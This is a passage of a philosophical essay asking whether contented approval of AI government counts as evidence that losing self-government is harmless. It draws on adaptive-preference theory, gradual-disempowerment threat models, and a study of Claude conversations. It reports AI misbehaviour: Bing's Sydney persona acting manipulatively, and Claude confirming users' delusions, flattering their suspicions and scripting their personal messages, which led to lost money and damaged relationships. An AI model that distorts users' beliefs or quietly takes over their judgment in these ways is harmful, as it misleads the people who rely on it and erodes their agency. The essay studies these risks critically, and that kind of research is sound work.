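Another experiment by Du and colleagues shows that it makes sense to keep options open when the right goal may not be among those being considered. They simulated a person trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks, with an assistant that could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. One version of the assistant guessed the destination from a list of two. When the true destination was on the list, this assistant always succeeded, and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. When it was missing, the assistant succeeded only 55% of the time, sometimes because it had put a block on the destination. An assistant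 that simply increased the person's options always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps. People who know what they want should still head straight for it, but after so many past moral errors we should probably suspect that the right answer isn't yet on our list, which gives us good reason to accept a slower route.

Uncertainty about values does not reduce what we lose by taking the slower route. It may even strengthen the complaint about delay, because one view we should take seriously is that the people dying now have the strongest claim on us. It also does not prevent a pause from becoming a refusal that nobody reconsiders.

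The value of keeping a choice open also depends on what people are uncertain about. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) argues that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve a natural asset, because later people may want it. This reasoning works for a forest if some of the people who grew up without it would still miss it. But if later generations will prefer whatever form of government they grow up with, we already know what they will prefer in either future, and we would learn nothing new about their preferences by waiting.

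A defender who isn't satisfied by this must be uncertain about what is *valuable* and hope that people can learn about it. People can learn some relevant facts, such as whether AI ministers keep their promises or whether people who stop governing themselves become passive in the rest of their lives. It is less clear that another fifty years would settle whether self-government is good for its own sake, since philosophers have argued about such questions for more than two thousand years. If Hanson is right that values mostly change for reasons other than argument, later people may hold a different view without having learned anything.

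This doubt lowers *q* in the formula, which matters even to someone who is certain that self-government is valuable and that an unregretted loss of it would be terrible. For her, *v* is 1, but she should prefer waiting to handing over now only if *q* is above a quarter. For someone certain that only contentment matters, *v* is 0, and he has no reason to wait, however good the judgment of later generations would be.

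## Does it matter how the future preferences were formed?

Later generations might approve of AI government because they have learned something people today don't know, or because they grew up with AI teachers, AI news and no other government to compare it with. In the second case, the loss of control would have helped to produce their approval, and someone who calls that loss a catastrophe could discount the approval without claiming to have better values than theirs. Critics answer that anyone can dismiss an opinion by telling an unflattering story about its origins.

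### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If somebody kept the fox away from the grapes, such a utilitarian would count no loss of welfare, because the fox thought the grapes were sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, which makes it hard to use his preferences to justify excluding him.

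Elster calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting their aspirations to their possibilities. If people adapted completely to whatever happened, every policy would satisfy them, so a theory that takes such preferences at face value couldn't recommend one policy over another. The theory would also count it as a success when the fox in Aesop's fable stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, which seems wrong.

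Elster doesn't object to wanting less. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide that she would live better if she wanted only what she could have, and then train herself to do so. She has a desire about her own desires and acts on it, which seems perfectly rational. Elster contrasts this deliberate character planning with the resignation of the fox, who didn't choose or notice the process that adjusted his desires to what he could get.

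Citizens of variant A of the contented country, who voted for AI government and can vote it out, might be character planners. After the vote, they could teach themselves not to care about politics, as a retired surgeon might teach herself not to miss the operating theatre. The first generation in variant C, where control slipped away without a vote, is more like the fox. They lost their influence and then found that they had never much cared for it. Their grandchildren differ from both groups because they never had a wish for self-government to give up, although Elster's term also covers preferences that were adaptive from the start.

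### How AI systems could shape what people want

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a population could end up with preferences of this kind. They treat ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses, as parasites exploit their hosts. Until now both kinds have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage they could do.

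AI could remove this limit in stages. At first, people write with AI systems that suggest phrases and influence their taste. The systems then become conversation partners, advisers and companions, and eventually much of the exchange of ideas happens between AI systems. Once AI systems produce, select and pass on most of culture, an idea can spread because it is easy for them to process and repeat, or because it benefits them, whether or not it does any good for the people who come to believe it.

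The nearest thing to an example so far is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave similarly. They think Sydney did little harm, but suggest it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it so easily.

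They also expect culture to change faster. Companies already test different versions of their content to see which is hardest to put down, and AI could search for such content much more thoroughly. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. People might have far less time to learn to resist whatever comes next.

In variant C, children might learn from AI tutors that their ministers are wise, that politics is tedious and that people used to govern themselves badly. All of this might be true, but if these beliefs would have spread whether or not they were true, the fact that everyone holds them is very weak evidence for them.

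We can illustrate this with rough, invented numbers. Suppose we think AI government is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and then learn that most people approve of it.

| | Chance of approval if AI government is good | Chance of approval if it is bad | Chance that it is good, given approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variant A** | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| **Variant C** | 95% | 90% | 51% |

In A, people can compare alternatives, complain and vote, so they would be unlikely to approve of a bad government. In C, people are likely to approve whether the government is good or bad, so their approval is very weak evidence that it is good, though it isn't evidence against AI government either.

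The mechanism is also a forecast that may prove wrong. As long as people can choose their AI tutors and companions, these systems will have to please them. That gives people some protection, but a system can please its users without serving their interests, as a casino can with its customers.

### Every preference has a history

The critic can reply that circumstances shape everyone's preferences. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They say in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of meaning "would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures". If being shaped by circumstances were enough to discredit a preference, it would also discredit their own concern about losing control.

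The critic can even accuse us of sour grapes, of belittling competent government because we couldn't have it. Until now, nobody could have had ministers who never tired, never took bribes and understood every budget. People had to govern themselves, so they may have learned to say that the arguments and compromises were good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if culture largely determines what people prefer, we can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. This works well for hunger or disease, which harm people in any culture. It helps less here, because people disagree about whether having no say in the laws is a harm, and the answer depends on one's theory of well-being.

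So a defender of the verdict can't dismiss a preference merely because circumstances produced it. She has to explain which ways of forming a preference make approval unreliable. The fox's story and the account of AI-shaped culture suggest four things to check.

### Whether the alternatives disappeared first

In Aesop's fable, the fox stops wanting the grapes only after he fails to reach them. If people stop wanting something only after it becomes unavailable, we should suspect that its loss changed their minds.

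In variant A, people can still return to self-government. In variant B, where the same informed vote can't be undone, the founders decided against self-government while they still had it, so their preference wasn't a response to losing it. Their grandchildren never had the choice, so their preference may be a response to not having it. In variant C, the order of events is harder to establish. People may have lost interest in elections because elections no longer decided anything, or they may have lost interest first and given up the decisions as a result.

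But the order of events isn't conclusive. Suppose a town bans smoking in restaurants over the objections of its smokers, most of whom come to prefer the new rule. They lost the option before they stopped wanting it, but they may have discovered that dinner is nicer without smoke. One way to find out would be to offer them the old arrangement again. If somebody lifted the fox to the trellis and he tasted the grapes and still refused them, we would believe him. Citizens in A get such an offer at every election, but nobody can make it in B or C.

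### Whether the preference survives knowledge of its origin

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test of this kind in 1991, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. In this test, you are autonomous with respect to a desire if you did not resist its development when you paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention. Your lack of resistance also must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and your reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asks whether you would feel alienated from the desire if you thought about it in light of how you came to have it.

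If the fox in the fable noticed that he was calling the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would probably find it hard to go on believing it. But a violinist who learns that she took up the instrument because her parents had one in the attic need not love it any less.

Citizens of A can read the public record of the debate and the vote, and their preference would probably survive reading it. Many of the grandchildren in B might also approve of what they read, though some might feel trapped. In C, a woman might learn that her childhood tutor dwelt on the failures of parliaments because pupils who heard about them spent more time with the tutor. Her preference fails the test if this dismays her, but if it doesn't, the reason might be that the same tutor taught her what to find dismaying.

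Christman's self-reflection condition should exclude such a case, but it's hard to apply to someone who has had no other education. Mele reports that Christman wanted to require both present rationality and rationality about how the desire developed. That would exclude people whose reasoning has declined, but not someone who reasons well from one-sided information.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether people endorse them on reflection, though he admits that it's hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can endorse almost anything after a moment's thought, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too much. For the woman in C, a fair standard might be that she knows how her tutor chose its lessons and has heard the case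 for self-government from someone who believes it.

### Whether those who shaped it gained from it

The fox deceived only himself. We have more reason to be suspicious of a preference when somebody else benefits from it. A dairy company that pays for nutrition lessons would like children to enjoy milk whether or not it is good for them. In the terms of the table, a teacher who stands to benefit makes approval more likely even if the thing approved of is bad.

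A lesson can be true even if the teacher benefits from it. Dentists make money from people who care about their teeth, and parents benefit from having affectionate children. It would help to know whether the teacher would have taught the same lesson even if it harmed the learner. The poultry-keeper in C. S. Lewis's comparison would have, but most parents probably wouldn't.

This worry arises even if AI systems have no interests of their own. If systems that make people more reliant on them get more use, those systems will spread, as seems to have happened in C. In B, we should ask who campaigned for the referendum and what they stood to gain. After the vote, ministers whom nobody can remove have less need to be popular, though contented people are easier to govern.

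Variant A does surprisingly badly on this criterion. AI ministers who face dismissal, or the companies that run them, have a strong reason to influence the news before each election. Human politicians have the same reason, so democracies often try to keep broadcasters and schools at some distance from the government. The approval of A's citizens is good evidence only if they have similarly distanced their broadcasters and schools from the AI ministers and the companies that run them.

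### Whether dissent stayed possible

Krook recalls that Northerners often remarked on how happy slaves in the American South looked as they sang in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, corrected them: "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy." Outsiders had misunderstood people who had not adapted to slavery but couldn't safely say what they thought.

Suppressing complaints can also cause adaptation, because a child who never hears anybody object may never think of objecting. So approval is more informative when people have heard the opposition. Suppose a tenth of the citizens in A campaign for self-government and the rest listen but aren't persuaded. The majority's approval is better evidence than unanimous praise would be in a country without any campaigners.

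In B, people may be just as free to speak but have less reason to. In C, dissent may be legal and still go unheard. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who refuse to use AI systems will lose social connections, and that parts of culture may become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. A dissenter would then depend on the AI systems she opposes to carry her message.

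### Applying the criteria to ourselves

These criteria count heavily against approval in C and the grandchildren's approval in B, but much less against approval by B's founders or A's citizens. We should also apply them to our own attachment to self-government, because they would be suspect if they only discredited other people's opinions.

Many people wanted a vote before they could have one, which is the best evidence that the preference for self-government is not just an adaptation to what people already have. Women who campaigned for suffrage and colonised peoples who demanded independence kept wanting what they were denied, unlike the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. But most voters in today's democracies inherited the right to vote, and none of them has had the chance to live under competent AI ministers, so their dislike of the idea may be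 partly adaptive.

Most of us can go on admiring democracy after learning that our schools taught us to admire it. But elected governments run many of those schools and benefit when pupils regard elections as the proper source of authority. We do better on dissent, since anyone in a free country can publish an argument for AI government.

So our attachment is better evidence than the contentment in C, but it isn't good enough to settle the matter.

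### Bargains and dupes

Some feminist philosophers think that talk of adaptive preferences insults the people it describes. Uma Narayan discusses women who veil or wear make-up because their community expects it. In her view, many of them care about their reputation and their elders' approval, for practical and emotional reasons, and bargain within those constraints. She contrasts them with the imagined "prisoner of patriarchy", whom others literally force to veil, and with the dupe who never thinks about it.

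People in the contented country may be bargaining too. A father in C might use an AI tutor because every other child has one and his daughter would fall behind without it. He isn't brainwashed, since he knows what he is giving up and has chosen sensibly from the options he has, but those options may still be bad. If he were offered a vote on limiting everyone's tutors, he might support the limit at once. So we can't infer much about what he thinks of the system from his contentment with the best choice it left him.

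Serene Khader writes in an essay in The Philosopher that people often describe women in poor countries as unable to make decisions about their own lives. Researchers give this explanation, for example, for why teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa leave school. Readers then begin to wonder whether people with few options really choose anything. But Khader has also warned that if we insist that deprived people are agents, we may lose sight of how others have wronged them.

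In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader criticises theories on which people can be autonomous only if their social conditions meet a moral standard that oppressive conditions fail. She argues that such theories have perverse results when we use autonomy to set the limits of paternalism. In C, for example, if living under AI rule made people non-autonomous by definition, a small group of rebels could claim that nobody's objections to the rebellion counted, even those of citizens who had thought hard about it.

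Narayan and Khader give us good reason to ask people what they want and to take their answers seriously. We can do that and still give an answer less weight as evidence about which future is better, as long as nobody uses this to justify overruling the person who gave it.

### What Barnes's work on disability implies

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the testimony of disabled people who say their lives are good. Others have suggested that these people have merely adapted to a bad situation. Barnes thinks Elster's account can't support this suggestion, because few of anyone's preferences meet its standard of rationality. She concentrates instead on an account from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, in which a preference is adaptive if limited options have shifted it towards something worse.

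This account is circular, because we can't classify a disabled woman's contentment as adaptive until we know that disability makes her life worse, which she denies. Her limited options don't show that her life is worse, because everyone's body limits their options. Men can't give birth, and nobody takes this as a reason to distrust men who say they are happy.

The same problem arises for anyone who calls the contented citizens' preferences adaptive in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* similarly describes adaptive preferences as unconscious accommodation to *oppressive* conditions. Before we could use either definition, we would have to show independently that life without self-government is worse or that AI rule is oppressive.

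But disabled people's testimony is much better evidence than contentment in C would be. Many of them became disabled as adults and can compare their lives before and after. They live among people who don't share their disability, in a culture that largely treats their lives as tragic. If they still say their lives are good, social pressure is an unlikely explanation. In C, nearly everything people hear encourages them to be content.

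Jessica Begon argues that these disputes confuse two meanings of "adaptive preference". It can mean that a preference is irrational and a bad guide to someone's interests, or only that it is a bad guide to what society owes them. The second meaning doesn't require us to judge anyone's rationality. For example, a man who has never wanted to vote may be entirely rational, but his country still owes him the right to vote.

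This lets the defender argue, more respectfully, that the citizens of B and C are entitled to a way back to self-government even though they don't want one, just as the man is entitled to his vote. But people can have excellent lives without something they are entitled to, so her argument supports a complaint about justice more easily than a verdict of existential catastrophe.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

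Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

Suppose Anna and Ben both prefer to live under AI ministers. Anna compared several countries before deciding, while Ben just got used to what he had. If AI government is good for people, Ben has been lucky and his preference does him no harm. If it is bad for people, Anna's careful preference is as bad for her as Ben's is for him. The quality of the government explains how their lives go, and the fact that Ben adapted to it seems to make no difference.

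Eftekhari disagrees with Dorsey in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), giving a psychological account of what is wrong with adaptive preferences while acknowledging that philosophers have offered many competing explanations and reached no consensus. But if the fault is irrationality, a child in C may not be at fault, because she has never had to talk herself out of wanting anything and may draw reasonable conclusions from what her teachers told her.

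If Dorsey is right, the fact that people adapted to a loss of control doesn't show that the loss was bad. But we can still use the history of their preferences to decide how much to trust their approval. Anna's approval is worth consulting, but we would be foolish to rely on Ben's, since it would be right only by chance.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from her perspective at one time in her life and unobjectionable from her perspective at another, because some experiences transform what people care about. For example, a woman who was 30 when C held its last meaningful election would have been appalled then to learn that she would one day stop caring about politics. Now 80, she is glad to be rid of politics, and her contentment is one of the good things in her life.

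Her grandson was born after that election, so he has no earlier perspective from which his contentment looks like a loss. If his life is worse than it could have been, that must be because of what he is missing, such as knowledge, achievement or a share in governing.

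## What do people who hand judgment to AI systems now say about it afterwards?

The contented country is hypothetical, but people already ask AI systems whom to trust, whether they themselves behaved badly and what to write to an ex-partner. Some of them later tell the system how things turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

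### A narrower kind of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are untrue to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the area is only scrubland, when endangered species live there. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might ask it to write her public comment because she is short of time, and end up with one that doesn't express what she thinks.

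Situational disempowerment differs from losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it isn't situationally disempowered, although he has very little power. Deferring to somebody doesn't count by itself, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once everyone has GPS. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. The citizens of variant A, who voted for AI government and can vote it out, might not be situationally disempowered.

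The two kinds may still be connected. Sharma and colleagues expect that people who work with AI will outcompete people who work alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If what people produce with AI reflects their values poorly, a growing share of the economy and culture could stop reflecting human values while humans still appear to be doing the work.

### What the conversations contained

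A chat transcript rarely shows what somebody really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient who depends on a doctor both for prescriptions and for an understanding of the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read them. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger one then rated each from "none" to "severe". On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, its rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

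The approximate frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the AI may distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgments** | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

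Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates this low are hard to measure. If the larger model wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, most of the conversations with that label would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The differences between topics are probably more reliable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

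Users mostly started these exchanges, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and they usually accepted the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their agency, and Claude as obliging. When Claude distorted beliefs, it most often agreed too readily with what the user already suspected. When it took over actions, it most often wrote complete scripts. In one group of conversations, it supplied romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them.

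### How users rated these conversations

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, about 80% of which had a thumbs up. Interactions with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average in all three categories: beliefs, value judgments and actions. We would expect lower ratings if users had noticed the problem and disliked it.

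Approval fell well below the average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but it stayed above the average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. The result for value judgments is the least secure, because Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed example on which to test their method of detecting these cases.

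Ratings are a weak guide to what people would think after a year. Users often give them on the spot, and the few who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A rating also covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Comparing ratings with the average for the whole period may also somewhat exaggerate how much users preferred conversations with disempowerment potential, because these became more common while the general share of thumbs up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later.

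Sharma and colleagues can't say why the potential for disempowerment rose. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Newer models may also have contributed, though the increase was gradual and didn't jump with a release.

AI companies often train their systems on human preferences, so high ratings for these conversations could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the highest-scoring replies barely changed how common disempowering answers were. This kind of training may not encourage an assistant to take over, but it doesn't reliably discourage it either.

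### Believers and senders

The most revealing evidence comes from two groups of about 50 cases each, which an AI model summarised. People in one group had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, for instance that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Many seemed to have acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending angry messages. Some lost money or got into legal trouble. Most of them kept their false beliefs, and some thanked Claude for helping them see the truth.

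People in the other group sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, usually to a romantic interest, a relative or an ex-partner. Many regretted it immediately, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues' method partly explains why people seem to notice when AI takes over their actions but not when it distorts their beliefs. They identified distorted beliefs by looking for users who had acted on something false, but they identified actions that didn't fit a user's values by looking for expressions of regret. The second approach would probably miss somebody who sent a message Claude wrote and was delighted with the result. The data therefore don't show that people usually regret sending such messages.

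The believers' case doesn't have this problem, because they weren't selected for being satisfied. They show that people can suffer serious losses by relying on an AI system and still be grateful to it. Their lack of regret comes from ignorance, one of the reasons set out at the start.

### When regret can serve as a warning

The people who sent messages could recognize their mistake more easily than the believers could. They quickly found out that something had gone wrong, often because the other person was hurt or blocked them, and they knew which message had caused it. They also had a sense of what they would have written themselves, so they could see that Claude's words weren't theirs. But a man who thinks his colleagues are conspiring against him interprets every new event through that belief, including the loss of his job.

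Regret may also have depended on the result. If one of the scripted messages had led to a happy marriage, the sender's love for his wife would probably have kept him from regretting the message, even though the words would have been no more his own.

So expressed regret is a useful warning, but its absence is poor reassurance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of conversations of a certain kind harm the user, and that 5% of harmed users and 1% of unharmed users express regret before the conversation ends. If a user expresses regret, the chance that the conversation was harmful rises from 10% to about 36%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 9.6%. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only if somebody expressed it in the same conversation, so we can learn very little from the silence of everyone else. They would miss a person who realises months later that she gave up too much,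 because she has no reason to go back to the old chat and say so.

The warning may also weaken as people come to rely on AI more. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The system's own messages therefore help to determine how much the person will follow later ones. For example, if η is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, someone who begins by following the advice 10% of the time will follow it about 80% of the time after 50 messages.

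This is theory without data from users, and it leaves out changes in what people want. But Oberman illustrates it with a familiar case. A driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. She never wanted to go anywhere different, and she wouldn't have felt a loss at any point. The people who regretted their messages could still compare Claude's words with their own, but someone who has let an assistant write for her for ten years may have nothing to compare its words with.

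In variant C, where control slipped away without a vote, the first ministers to delegate a budget might notice that the result wasn't what they would have chosen. Their successors would be less likely to notice, because they would never have written a budget themselves. If the harm also took twenty years to appear and had a dozen possible causes, hardly anybody would know what to regret. People who want to use regret as a warning should therefore look for it early, among those who still do some of the work themselves.

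### What longer studies could add

User ratings and single chats can't show whether people remain satisfied. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 that studied the psychological effects of using AI over a longer period. In one, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that it didn't improve their well-being. In the other, Kirk and colleagues examined relationships between people and AI and also found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. If people readily follow advice that does them no noticeable good, their following it is weak evidence that it helps. But a lack of benefit isn't a harm, and it doesn't show whether these people wished they had relied on AI less.

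To address the dispute more directly, researchers could randomly assign some people to use an assistant for personal decisions for six months, take it away for a month, and then ask them and the control group how they want to live from then on. After a month of deciding for themselves, the people who had used the assistant could compare the two ways of living, which most people in variant C can't do. Some might still ask for the assistant back because they had lost the habit of deciding, so the researchers would also have to ask for their reasons.

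### Two readings of the same data

Someone who denies that an unregretted loss of control would be a catastrophe can find a lot of support in this evidence. Severe cases are rare, and users ask for the help they get and like it. Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People have always taken their problems to priests, doctors and grandmothers, and if many of them really prefer to let someone else decide, a future in which AI systems decide for them may suit them.

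The critic can also question the labels. In one of the artificial prompts, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both sample replies recommend eating and then going back to the report. The grading model classed the reply that only gave instructions as disempowering and approved of the one that added that the user knew their own situation best. But a hungry person who asks for a decision and gets a good one doesn't seem to have lost anything.

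A defender of the verdict will point to the believers and argue that if people can be grateful for advice that lost them their money and their friends, a whole population's gratitude doesn't prove that it is well governed. She can add that users gave higher ratings where they were handing over more of their judgment, so we should expect high approval during a gradual loss of control, whether or not the loss is harmful. If the wish to defer is as deep as the critic says, people may also give up control without anyone taking it from them.

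Her reading adds to the case for discounting approval in variant C, but it is much less useful to her against variant A. The believers were wrong about facts, and many of the people who regretted their messages had damaged relationships they cared about. Almost everyone would call these outcomes bad, whatever they think of self-government. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, people who defer to an AI system aren't disempowered if they understand what they are doing and get what they value from it, however much they defer. So the critic can accept every finding and still hold that such people have lost nothing.

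Both readings are also weaker when applied to a whole civilisation instead of individuals. A person who regrets an AI-written message can write the next one herself, and her friends can tell her that she doesn't sound like herself. In the contented country, everyone has handed over the same decisions, so nobody outside the arrangement can point out the change. But the critic can't assume that people who like letting an AI write their text messages would also want it to decide their laws, since many people who gladly let a doctor choose their medicine would object if the doctor also chose their government.
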